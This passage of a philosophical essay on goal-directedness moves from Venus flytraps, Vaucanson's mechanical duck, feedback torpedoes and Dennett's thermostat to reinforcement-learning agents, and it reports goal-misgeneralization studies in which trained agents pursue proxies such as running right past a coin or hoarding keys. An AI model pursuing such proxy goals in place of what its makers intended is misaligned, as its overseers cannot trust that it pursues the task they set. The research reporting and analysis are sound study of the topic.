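4. Further touches increase this activity, along with that of a gene for a channel that takes up sodium, which the prey releases as it decomposes.

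Each of these steps makes sense for a plant that feeds on insects. A single touch might come from a raindrop, but an insect is likely to touch the hairs again. Once the trap has closed, a struggling insect keeps bending the hairs. If nothing bends them, the trap usually reopens within a day or so, and the plant avoids wasting enzymes on something it can't use.

If we are talking about function, the trap closes in order to feed the plant, and we can even say that it closes in order to digest the insect. Touches to the same hairs control both capture and the early stages of digestion. In the thrush, sight controls the peck, and the gut deals with the berry after the bird has swallowed it. If a close connection between catching food and digesting it were enough to show that an organism aims to digest, the flytrap would be a better example than the thrush.

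But the sequence can begin without any food. Böhm and colleagues switched on the genes just by touching the hairs. The plant may also stop before digestion is properly under way, and chemicals from real prey help keep the process going. These controls let the plant match its response to what it has caught, but they don't show that it has any concept of an insect or of digestion.

A Venus flytrap doesn't need to understand numbers to respond to the second touch and not the first. Researchers in Japan reported in 2020 that a touch raises the level of calcium in the leaf's cells. The level then falls, but a second touch soon enough after the first raises it past the point at which the trap closes. We can still say that the plant counts touches, as long as we mean only that the number of touches affects what it does.

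Bennett's rule leaves little room for thoughts or wants here, since a fairly simple account of touches, signals and thresholds explains the trap's behaviour. Burge doesn't think plants behave, in his sense of the word, but many biologists use the word more widely and would count the snap. Burge could point out that each trap responds to its own hairs, so it is easier to say that a leaf closes than that the whole plant does something. But then the plant fails to act because of how its response is organised, not because it lacks a nervous system, which paramecia also lack.

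Okasha mentions the biologist Anthony Trewavas, who insists that plants are literally intelligent. Okasha doesn't dismiss such views, which usually rest on the fact that organisms can adjust to their surroundings or learn. But he doubts that these abilities always involve mental representations, and notes that behaviour is often flexible only within narrow limits. The flytrap can adjust its enzymes to how much an insect struggles, but it can't follow one that has escaped or try another way of catching it.

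### Must every goal begin with an intention?

Biologists say that the bacterium has a goal, but few think that it intends anything. On what Ernest Nagel called the *intentional view*, the central case of pursuing a goal is a person or animal that has an intention, and other cases count only if they are similar enough. Okasha explains that one of Nagel's objections was that this view couldn't make sense of goals in organisms that can't have intentions, in parts of organisms or in machines.

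The intentional view does have the advantage of explaining how a goal can account for the steps that lead to it. A future result can't cause those steps, but an intention exists before them. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield tried to extend this advantage to organisms without intentions. He argued that our core idea of a goal involves wanting something, but that we also apply the idea to processes caused by an inner state sufficiently *like* wanting.

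Nagel replied with the example of a tadpole. He thought that its development into a frog was directed towards a goal, and that part of its genetic material might even represent the adult frog. But he saw no useful sense in which the genetic material was like a desire or a belief. Okasha agrees, since growing legs is not much like trying to get something.

Woodfield's broader comparison with wanting may be reasonable for the toad and the wasp, strained for the bacterium and no help with the tadpole. A hungry toad may turn towards prey, go round a fence to reach it and leave bees alone after being stung. The wasp's visit to a nest can affect what she brings there the next day. A bacterium keeps only a brief chemical record of its surroundings, and the tadpole's genes don't respond to a desired result.

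Nagel concluded that intentions can't be what makes all these processes goal-directed, and looked instead for observable features, such as persistence. But a defender of the intentional view could accept his examples and deny that they literally involve goals. On that view, biologists who talk about the tadpole's goal are comparing its development to something a person might intend.

Okasha gives several reasons to doubt that goal-directed processes form a single natural kind. Scientists explain a tadpole's growth, a salamander's regrowth of a limb and a salmon's journey home in quite different ways, and understanding one doesn't help us understand how the others work. Perhaps we group these processes together only because they all remind us of someone trying to reach a result.

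We can describe the behaviour of simple organisms without settling that question. If we say that a bacterium's behavioural goal is to reach more sugar, we predict that it will keep drifting towards sugar after a disturbance, and experimenters can test this. We don't have to attribute an intention to the bacterium or suppose that the same kind of mechanism guides a salmon. To explain how the bacterium reaches the sugar, we also have to describe its receptors, its runs and tumbles, and how it compares concentrations over a few seconds.

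## The mechanical duck, the torpedo and the thermostat

In 1739 the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson showed paying visitors in Paris a mechanical duck. It stretched out its neck, took grain from a person's hand, swallowed it and, after a pause, released something from its tail that looked like droppings. If a live duck had done this, people would readily have said that it pecked in order to eat. But the mechanical duck didn't need food, whereas even a bacterium that swims towards a sugar it can't use belongs to a kind of creature that does.

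### A duck that couldn't digest

Vaucanson said that the grain dissolved in the duck's stomach and that tubes carried the remains to its tail. He admitted that this wasn't complete digestion, since it made no blood and nourished nothing, but the grain never reached the stomach. In *The Defecating Duck, Or, The Ambiguous Origins of Artificial Life*, Riskin (2003) describes an observer who examined the swallowing mechanism closely in 1783 and found that the grain stopped at the bottom of the mouth tube. The pause between swallowing and excreting was also too short for grain to dissolve. The observer concluded that someone must have loaded the tail with imitation droppings before each performance.

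Vaucanson's purposes were presumably to impress people and earn money, and perhaps to show how an animal's body might work. The function of the duck's pecking was to make the duck look as though it was eating. An artefact's function, unlike a biological function, comes from the people who design and use it, but it isn't the same as their purpose. Vaucanson would have failed if nobody had come to the exhibition, however well the duck worked, and a jammed tail would have been a malfunction even if the visitors had been delighted.

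Neither Vaucanson's purpose nor the duck's function gave the duck a goal of its own. If a visitor had pulled the grain away, the clockwork would presumably have moved the bill in the same way and closed it on nothing, whereas a live duck would have tried again. So "the duck pecked in order to look as though it was eating" is true as a claim about function, but "the duck pecked in order to get the grain" is false if it means that the duck had an aim, or even a behavioural goal.

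Real digestion wouldn't have changed this. According to the American Physical Society, the Belgian artist Wim Delvoye later built the "Cloaca Machine", which does turn food into waste by mechanical and chemical means. But someone has to feed it, and when the food runs out, it does nothing to get more or to keep its digestion going.

### Purpose as behaviour that corrects itself

In 1943 a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer argued that some machines, unlike the duck, have purposes of their own. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their proposal to the war work of the mathematician, Norbert Wiener, and the engineer, Julian Bigelow, who had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that reduces the gap between how things are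 and some other state.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) define behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy, and *purposeful* if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. They concede that "can interpret" is vague, but they think our own voluntary actions show that purpose is real. When someone decides to drink from a glass of water, she chooses to bring the glass to her mouth, but doesn't choose which muscles to contract or in what order.

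They didn't think every machine was purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no particular result. A clock has a use, but its hands aren't moving towards any final position. A gun also has a use, but it works just as well when someone fires it at random. But they thought a torpedo that seeks its target was purposeful in itself.

The difference is *negative feedback*, which means that the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next and reduces the error. A simple torpedo that homes in on sound might work like this:

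1. A microphone on each side of the nose picks up the noise of a ship's propellers.
2. If the noise is louder on the right, the ship is to the right of the torpedo's course. The difference in loudness serves as a measure of the error.
3. The difference operates the rudder, and the torpedo turns right.
4. As it turns, the difference shrinks, and the rudder swings back towards the centre.
5. If the ship changes course, the noise becomes unequal again, and the torpedo turns again.

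A shell fired from a gun has no equivalent of the last step, because the ship's movements don't affect the shell's path once it has left the barrel.

Feedback doesn't guarantee success, because the correction can be too strong. Suppose the torpedo corrects its course at regular intervals, each time turning by *k* times the error. Each correction then multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. If the ship begins 20 degrees to the right, two different values of *k* produce very different results:

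| Size of each correction | Start | After one correction | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the error (*k* = 0.5) | 20° right | 10° right | 5° right | 2.5° right |
| Two and a half times the error (*k* = 2.5) | 20° right | 30° left | 45° right | 67.5° left |

The error shrinks only if *k* is between 0 and 2. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this kind of failure in a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, turns back too sharply and swings more and more widely until it misses. They compare it to a patient with a damaged cerebellum lifting a glass of water. The patient's hand swings further from side to side as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. On their account, the patient and the machine both have a purpose but can't carry it out.

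They also distinguished between following a target and predicting where it will be. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is heading, while an amoeba moves towards whatever it is responding to. The torpedo in the example is more like the amoeba, since it steers towards the current source of the noise. A more elaborate torpedo could predict the ship's path and steer to intercept it.

Feedback, like an intention, can explain behaviour without any future event causing it. The torpedo turns because of the noise reaching it now, not because of a later collision, which may never happen. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought scientists had been right to reject causes that come after their effects, but wrong to abandon the study of purpose as well.

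It is less clear what they should say about very quick movements. They noted that a frog's strike at a fly is probably too fast for the frog to correct once it has begun, but still called it purposeful. They also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Perhaps they meant that signals from the fly have to guide the strike at some point, possibly before it starts. But then it is hard to deny that a carefully aimed gun behaves purposefully, unless we count the gunner as part of the system.

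### Taylor's compass needle

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the proposal covered far too much. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950), he pointed out that under the proposal's definition even a stationary object "behaves" when other things move around it, because its relation to its surroundings changes. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless object's behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

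One of his examples was a compass needle. When pushed away from north, the needle swings back, so it seems to correct an error. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (von Glasersfeld, 1990) reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener called this behaviour passive, but conceded that it would be desirable to call it purposeful, with the needle's resting position as the goal. By that standard, a door that a spring pulls shut is purposeful too, though few people would say that it is trying to close.

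Von Glasersfeld thinks the needle is a misleading example, because the earth's magnetic field determines where it points, just as a horse determines where a cart goes. The needle has no internal setting that someone could change to make it point elsewhere in the same field. A feedback device, by contrast, compares what it senses with an internal reference value, so its behaviour depends on both. When a room is at 18 degrees, for example, a thermostat will switch the heating on if someone has set it to 20 and leave it off if someone has set it to 15.

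This is a good reason to treat the torpedo and the needle differently, but it wouldn't satisfy Taylor. In his rejoinder, he explained purpose in terms of what an agent wants and believes. He used these words broadly. If a man's chair collapses under him, for example, Taylor would say the man had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Even in this broad sense, a dial setting doesn't look much like a desire. Taylor could accept that the thermostat reliably reaches a certain state and still deny that reaching it is anyone's purpose except the householder's.

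### A cat waiting at an empty mousehole

Israel Scheffler, an American philosopher, raised two objections that don't depend on lifeless examples. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses both.

Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. If the hole is empty, no mouse is sending signals that could correct the cat's behaviour, but the cat may well be waiting there in order to catch a mouse. We could say that signals from the hole are guiding the cat, but the hole isn't its goal.

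A related problem is that the same behaviour can have several actual or possible results. The cat at the mousehole would chase a mouse if one came out, but it would also go to a bowl of cream if someone put one nearby. It isn't crouching in order to get cream. When it catches a mouse, it also makes the kitchen quieter and saves some cheese, but these aren't its goals either.

The thrush's peck raises the same difficulty, since it leads to digestion as well as to a berry in the bill. If a goal is just a final condition that behaviour reliably leads to, it is hard to see why the thrush's goal should be to swallow the berry and not to digest it.

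A defender of the feedback account can answer that the goal is whichever of these results sends back the signals that correct the behaviour. While the thrush is pecking, the sight of the berry and its bill helps it adjust its aim, and nothing in its gut does this. Feeding as a whole may be different because, as the cedar waxwings showed, a bird's blood sugar can affect how long it goes on eating. So the same bird may have one behavioural goal in each peck and another over a morning.

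A waxwing's blood sugar level corrects its feeding, and digestion is just the usual way of raising that level, so the second goal still isn't quite digestion. If an experimenter put sugar straight into the bird's blood, it would presumably stop eating sooner, even though it had digested less. The feedback account can therefore distinguish some results that a casual observer would treat as the same. But a behavioural goal of this kind still needn't be the waxwing's aim.

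### Plasticity, persistence and the marble

Gerd Sommerhoff, who wrote about purpose in living things, and Ernest Nagel tried to improve on the feedback account by describing goal-directed behaviour across a range of circumstances. They relied on Nagel's two marks of such behaviour, plasticity (reaching the same result by different routes) and persistence (compensating for disturbances).

In Sommerhoff's example, a rat that has learned to find food in a maze swims to the food when the maze is flooded. It can't just have learned a series of leg movements, because swimming requires different ones. Nagel's main example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent even when a person drinks a lot or sweats. Neither example depends on a single feedback loop or on the goal being an object that sends out signals.

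The marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl has the first mark and seems to have the second. If someone flicks it up the side, it rolls back, and the further up it goes, the more strongly gravity pulls it back.

Nagel followed Sommerhoff in adding a condition called orthogonality to exclude such cases. Okasha finds it somewhat obscure, but roughly, it requires that the disturbance and the correction be able to vary independently. A torpedo meets the condition because someone could cut the wire between its microphones and its rudder, and it would then drift off course with its rudder straight. The marble doesn't, because its place on the slope fixes the force that pulls it back, so there is no connection to cut. The same reasoning excludes Taylor's compass needle.

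The condition doesn't exclude everything we might want it to. In a toilet cistern, a float rises with the water and closes a valve when the tank is full. A plumber could unhook the float from the valve, so the two can vary independently. The cistern refills after each flush and makes up for a small leak. By these standards, it has the goal of being full. That seems harmless if we mean a behavioural goal, but it shows that having such a goal requires very little.

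Persistence also doesn't help with the cat at the empty hole, which is just sitting still and has nothing to correct. Tugby shows why we can't define waiting for a mouse by saying that the cat would have caught one if it had come out, chasing it if necessary. Suppose that the moment a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would offer the cat some salmon, and it would forget about the mouse. The cat wouldn't have caught the mouse, but it was still waiting for one. We could add "unless something got in the way", but if that covers anything that would stop the cat from catching the mouse, the definition is trivially true and fits any cat.

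Asking what the cat would do also doesn't rule out the bowl of cream as its goal, since the cat would pursue that too. It might be better to ask why it keeps crouching at this particular hole. If it learned that the mice had moved to another hole, it would probably move too, but it wouldn't choose to wait for cream at a mousehole. But this answer depends on what the cat has learned, and Nagel had hoped to identify goals without looking inside the animal.

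Okasha thinks attempts of this kind have failed because no version manages to exclude the marble while also picking out a single goal and allowing for a goal that is never reached or doesn't exist, such as a salmon's home stream that has dried up. He also points out that people can be less persistent than the theory requires. A man may start learning the piano, get bored and take up cycling. We still say he was trying to learn the piano, and Okasha thinks we say so because of what the man had in mind, not any pattern in his behaviour.

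That leaves Okasha's tentative suggestion that goal-directed things share an inner state that represents the goal. The thermostat's setting might look like a very simple state of this kind. It exists even if the boiler is broken and the room never reaches 20 degrees, so it would explain how a thermostat can have a goal it never reaches.

Tugby doubts that such simple devices literally represent anything. He explores the idea that being directed at a goal is a real property of some systems, one that explains what they would do and isn't just the fact that they would do it. In the same way, a glass's fragility explains why it would break if someone dropped it, and the glass is still fragile in a padded box. This idea would avoid the problem with the salmon and the owner, but we would still need a way to find out which property the cat has.

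### Dennett's thermostat

Daniel Dennett thought we could attribute goals to something without first finding a special kind of inner state in it. In "True Believers" (1981), he describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know about its parts. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will act accordingly.

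The intentional stance works on a thermostat. If we suppose that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder, we correctly predict that it will turn on the heating. Dennett was willing to say that the thermostat has a few very simple beliefs and desires, because for Dennett, having beliefs and desires is just a matter of behaving in ways that this method predicts well.

He didn't think this made everything an agent. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes it is already in the best place adds nothing to what we know from the physical stance. The method also does badly with Vaucanson's duck. If we supposed the duck wanted grain, we would expect it to turn towards grain on the other side of the table, but it wouldn't.

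Dennett also stressed how little there is to a thermostat's beliefs. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank if connected to a float and a tap, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. If engineers added sensors and ways of acting, so that it could detect draughts, close windows and order fuel, it would suit fewer other situations. There would then be more reason to say that its inner states were about a house. Dennett saw no particular moment at which such a machine would go from seeming to have beliefs to really having them.

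Critics say that this makes goals depend on the observer. A householder may find it useful to say that the thermostat wants a warmer room, while an engineer who knows the circuit has no need to. Beings who knew enough physics might not need to attribute wants to people either. If a thing has a goal only because someone finds it convenient to describe it that way, it seems that the goal could disappear for an observer who knew more.

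Dennett replied that observers can choose which stance to take but can't choose whether it works. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. If they watched someone order shares from a stockbroker, they could predict exactly how the buyer's fingers and vocal cords would move. But they might not see that the buyer could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. These ways share a pattern that exists whether or not the Martians notice it.

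This is a good answer to the claim that observers invent goals. It is less helpful when two attributions predict the behaviour equally well. "The thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees" and "the thermostat wants its sensor at 20 degrees" usually lead to the same predictions. But if someone lights a candle beside the sensor, the heating stays off while the rest of the room gets cold. Only the second attribution predicts this. If no test could separate two attributions, Dennett would say there is no further fact about which is right.

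We can compare claims about the thrush in the same way. Suppose someone hangs up indigestible beads that look and taste like berries. If the thrush wanted to digest its food and knew what the beads were, it would leave them alone. If it only wanted berries, or small red things that taste like berries, it would eat them, at least until they made it ill. We could also predict that it would eat them by saying that it wants to digest but mistakes the beads for food. But this extra belief doesn't improve the prediction, so the intentional stance gives us no reason to attribute it.

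Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right that no sharp line separates really having beliefs and desires from merely behaving as if one had them. This would fit the fact that most biological traits come in degrees. Some cases can still be clear, just as some people are clearly tall although no exact height separates tall people from the rest. And if something behaved in every respect as if it had intentions, no experiment could show that it lacked them. Bennett, by contrast, would see no reason to attribute wants to a thermostat, because a single mechanism explains everything it does.

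### Whose purpose is it?

Some machines clearly have only the purposes they borrow from their makers or users, as people often say of machines in general. Von Glasersfeld takes a distinction from Gordon Pask, a British cyberneticist. When someone designs a cigarette lighter, lighting cigarettes is the purpose *for* it, and once the lighter exists, that purpose is also *in* it. Archaeologists who dug up an unfamiliar gadget and found that it made a flame might call this the purpose *of* the gadget, without knowing anything about its designer. A lighter can have a purpose in all three senses without doing anything to reach a goal.

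A torpedo is different, because it may steer towards something its makers or users didn't intend. A badly designed homing torpedo may turn round and hit the ship that fired it if that ship is the loudest thing nearby. Rosenblueth and Wiener had made a similar point about a weapon that is organised to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's wishes. Tugby adds that, on views such as Nagel's, a machine that came together by accident could still have a goal. So the torpedo's behavioural goal depends on how it works now, even though its function depends on the people who wanted it.

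Von Glasersfeld notes that the user of a thermostat or a target-finding weapon always sets its goal, whereas a prisoner planning an escape sets his own. The prisoner imagines being free and works out what he must do to get there. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for the source of an organism's own goals in the way it maintains itself. A torpedo has no goals of this kind, since it destroys itself when it succeeds. But a honeybee often dies after stinging an intruder, and it would be strange to conclude that it had no goal. An account based on self-maintenance therefore has to consider how the bee lives as a whole, not just what one sting does for it.

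Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, is closer to the feedback theorists. He argues that organisms are collections of negative-feedback systems that control what they perceive. On such a view, a thrush is far more complex than a thermostat but works on the same principle, so it would be hard to deny the thermostat a goal just because it is made of metal.

Dennett went further and questioned whether even people have purposes that are wholly their own. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he describes an American drinks machine that accepts quarters and is moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Accepting that coin is a mistake if the owner still wants quarters, but not if the owner put the machine there to collect the local coins, even though its mechanism is the same in both cases. Dennett thought natural selection plays the owner's part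 for us, so what our inner states are about also depends on what they are for.

This may be right about functions, but it doesn't follow that every aim with an outside source is borrowed. A sheepdog circles sheep because farmers bred dogs to do this and a shepherd trained this one. But the dog itself watches the sheep and heads them off, and it may do the same to a group of children when no one wants it to. The dog now has the aim itself, and its breeders' purposes explain how it came to have it.

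The thermostat is much further from having an aim. It acts to keep the room at 20 only while the dial is set to 20, and when its owner turns the dial to 15, it keeps the room at 15 instead. The owner can read its goal off the dial. Engineers can't do this with a machine that has learned its behaviour through training, so they may have to study it more as the shepherd studies the dog.

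## AI agents: what training rewards and what the agent pursues

Engineers who use *reinforcement learning* let a machine, called an *agent*, try things instead of specifying in advance what it should do at each moment. They score what happens with a number called the *reward* and adjust the agent so that it does more of whatever led to high scores. The agent need not be pursuing the reward, or even the thing its makers rewarded, just as a bird need not be pursuing digestion even though digestion has shaped what it eats.

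### How reward shapes behaviour

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes a program that learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. For each situation and each possible move, it estimated how much reward would follow in the long run. After each move, it worked out how wrong the estimate had been:

error = reward just received + *d* × (estimate for the best next move) − old estimate

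Here *d* is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. The program then changed the old estimate to reduce the error.

Suppose a reward of 10 lies three moves away, *d* is 0.9, every estimate starts at zero, and the program corrects the whole error each time. When it first gets the reward, its estimate for the third move rises to 10. On the next attempt, the estimate for the second move rises to 9 (0.9 × 10), even though that move earns nothing by itself. On the attempt after that, the estimate for the first move rises to 8.1. The program comes to favour the first move because of the reward it gets two moves later.

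Reward helps explain what a trained agent does, but whether the agent is pursuing the reward is a separate question, as it was for Sclafani's rats and the starch. Butlin sees a similar pattern in natural selection, which works on populations, and learning, which works on individual systems. A trait or habit affects the surroundings, and these effects help determine whether it lasts.

The parallel with digestion is imperfect. A thrush that digested nothing would starve, but a game-playing agent will play as before if its makers stop rewarding it after training. The makers also choose what to reward, whereas nobody chose digestion as a test for birds to pass. A bird can feel some effects of digestion, such as fullness or nausea, while a network that chooses moves from the picture alone may have no way to detect its reward.

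### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a network on a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent controls a figure that starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. The levels varied, so the agent couldn't just memorise a route, but in every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, beside a wall.

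The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, getting the coin and reaching the end had always happened together, so the reward couldn't favour one over the other. Fodor had made a similar point about natural selection and the frog's flies.

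"Getting to the end" is also ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall. To test this, the researchers let the figure pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, so "moving right" describes its behaviour better than "going to the wall".

The training method also used a second network, called the *critic*, which estimated how much reward was still to come and helped to train the network that chose the moves. The makers had rewarded coins, but the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. The figure, meanwhile, ran right. As with the pigeons that pecked away their grain, we could ask which part shows what the whole agent is after. The network that chooses the moves seems the better candidate, since it alone controls the figure.

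In another game, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying. An appetite for keys had worked well enough in training, as an appetite for grit does for a pigeon.

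These experiments are several years old, and researchers soon found ways to reduce the problem. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the coin agent by placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another paper, repeated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in it.

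In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) set a harder problem by keeping the coin at the end of every rewarded level and giving the agent no reward information in the new levels. Their method, ACE, compared pictures from the two sets of levels and produced two candidate goals, roughly "get the coin" and "go to the right". One version of the agent pursued both goals. For the other version, a person looked at a picture representing each goal and chose the correct one.

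| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule of always going right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent got the coin in more than half of the levels, but a rule that ignored coins did almost as well. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. Armstrong and colleagues say that ACE solves the problem, but that seems too strong, because the best version still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. ACE is also proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check it.

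The original agent probably wasn't moving right in order to get the coin even in training, when nearly every successful run ended with the agent getting the coin. Moving the coin only let the researchers see what the agent was already doing.

### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of test to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A stone that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

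They imagine a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the ground, so one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it chooses left, its chance is only 0.3. Suppose someone starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, which reverses the two figures. If the mouse had been going right in order to get the cheese, it should switch to the left once it has had an opportunity to learn about the change. This test is close to Dickinson's second criterion.

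The mouse can pass this test only if it can still learn. Developers often stop adjusting a game-playing system once it is good enough. After that, it generally can't adapt to new consequences, so by this definition it usually isn't an agent. A thermostat isn't one either, because it would keep turning on the heater in a cold room even if someone had converted the heater into a cooler.

But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, and training in a changed game would have produced a different player. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the agent as the device together with the process that made it. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

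This gives a plausible account of the coin agent. If the makers had moved the coin during training, the training would have adapted to its new position, but when the coin was moved afterward, the trained agent kept running right. The account is harder to apply to a system that can adapt without further training. For example, a language model may read an error message halfway through a task and try something else, even though its developers stopped adjusting it months earlier.

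### Putting a number on the mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They choose a result that a system might be pursuing and work out how it would behave if it pursued that result with different degrees of competence. They then find which degree of competence best predicts what the system actually does, and measure how much better that prediction is than random guessing.

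In their example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A mouse sees where it is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model of a cheese-seeking mouse therefore also gives an 80 per cent chance of going towards the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a model predicts by taking the logarithm of the probability it gave to each thing the mouse did, and averaging:

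- The cheese-seeking model scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
- Random guessing scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.
- The difference, −0.50 − (−0.69), is 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible with two choices, and so would a mouse that always ran away from it. A mouse that moved at random would score 0. The measure shows how well the cheese helps predict the mouse's behaviour. It doesn't show whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding the cheese, though a minus sign could mark the difference.

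Researchers testing simulated agents varied how many neighbouring squares of a grid gave a reward. When more squares did, the rewarded goal scored lower as a predictor of the agents' behaviour, because an agent could more easily do well without pursuing it. The narrower goal of reaching only the nearest rewarded square still predicted their behaviour well. So the goal that best fits an agent's behaviour can be narrower than the one its makers rewarded.

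One of their theorems applies directly to the thrush. If an agent's actions affect a later result only through an earlier one, the agent scores at least as high for the earlier result as for the later one. So when pecking affects digestion only by getting berries swallowed, the thrush must score at least as high for swallowing as for digesting, even if digestion is its real aim. To tell the two aims apart, an experimenter would need something like the indigestible beads.

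The score also depends on which results the researchers think of measuring. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation can get the top score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. They treat the score as evidence, and warn that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

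### Is there anything to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. If there is no cheese in the grid, they argue, looking for cheese can't be told apart from wandering at random, so the measure can't show whether a mouse wants cheese. Scheffler's example of the cat at the empty mousehole raised the same difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether a mouse that goes to the cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If two mice respond to each other's choices, the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

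Looking inside a system may not reveal its goals either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to predict from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that these settings don't directly encode goals, because different settings can produce the same behaviour. But they concede that the failure might be due to the program that read the settings. The networks also only sorted points into two groups, so it is doubtful that they had goals.

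The mouse examples are more persuasive, but they mainly show that we can't identify a goal from behaviour in one situation. If someone puts the cheese back, or offers the mouse a different food that would satisfy its hunger, the competing descriptions lead to different predictions, though someone has to think of those descriptions first. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe how agents behave in realistic simulations, but researchers would still have to decide what to change in the simulations.

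Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a method that tries to separate goal-directedness from ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues first estimate what a language model can do in controlled settings. They then work out how well it could do a task with those abilities and see how far it uses them. Suppose a model can reliably look up and compare prices but checks only five suppliers when asked to find the cheapest of twenty. Lack of ability wouldn't explain this. Hershberger used similar reasoning to rule out weak legs as an explanation for what his chicks did.

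This shows how fully the model pursues a task someone has set, but not why. A model that checked all twenty suppliers might have been trying to find the cheapest one, satisfy a customer or get a good score from whoever was grading it.

### Whose goals are they?

Perhaps a trained machine has no goals of its own, and the only purposes are those of its designers, who write the program, choose the reward and decide when the training has worked. According to Butlin, Dretske claimed in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, on the grounds that real intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed networks that learn.

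Dretske's own theory of action seems to apply to such networks. Butlin illustrates the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird enters a certain visual state when it sees a red pellet. Pecking in that state has brought it something tasty, so the state comes to cause pecking. For Dretske, the bird then pecks because of something like a belief that there are red pellets in front of it.

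Butlin thinks this theory is too broad, because it also fits AlexNet, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet received the correct label after each attempt. It learned to label pandas correctly because some of its internal patterns occurred when there was a panda in the picture. AlexNet has the function of classifying pictures, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

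Butlin argues that AlexNet lacks a kind of learning that depends on the later effects of its outputs. The label it gives one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, whereas the Atari program's moves affect what it sees next. The Atari program's training favours moves that help it over a whole game. Butlin concludes that parts of both systems can have functions, but that only the Atari program has goals.

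This argument depends on the system's history. A second network trained only to copy the Atari program's moves might play identically, but Butlin wouldn't count it as an agent. He would still count the original program as an agent after its training had stopped, although by then it would generally fail Kenton and colleagues' test.

A language model that has learned only to predict the next word isn't an agent on this view, because its predictions during training don't affect the text it sees next. It could become an agent if developers then trained it with rewards on tasks where early steps affected later ones.

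Butlin's goals are standards for judging how well a whole system performs. The coin agent failed by such a standard when it ran past the coin, because its training had selected moves that led to reward. Butlin says he isn't explaining what it is to have a goal in mind, or how goal-directed behaviour differs from habit. His goals are therefore more like biological functions than aims, and we can't use them to work out which result the agent was after.

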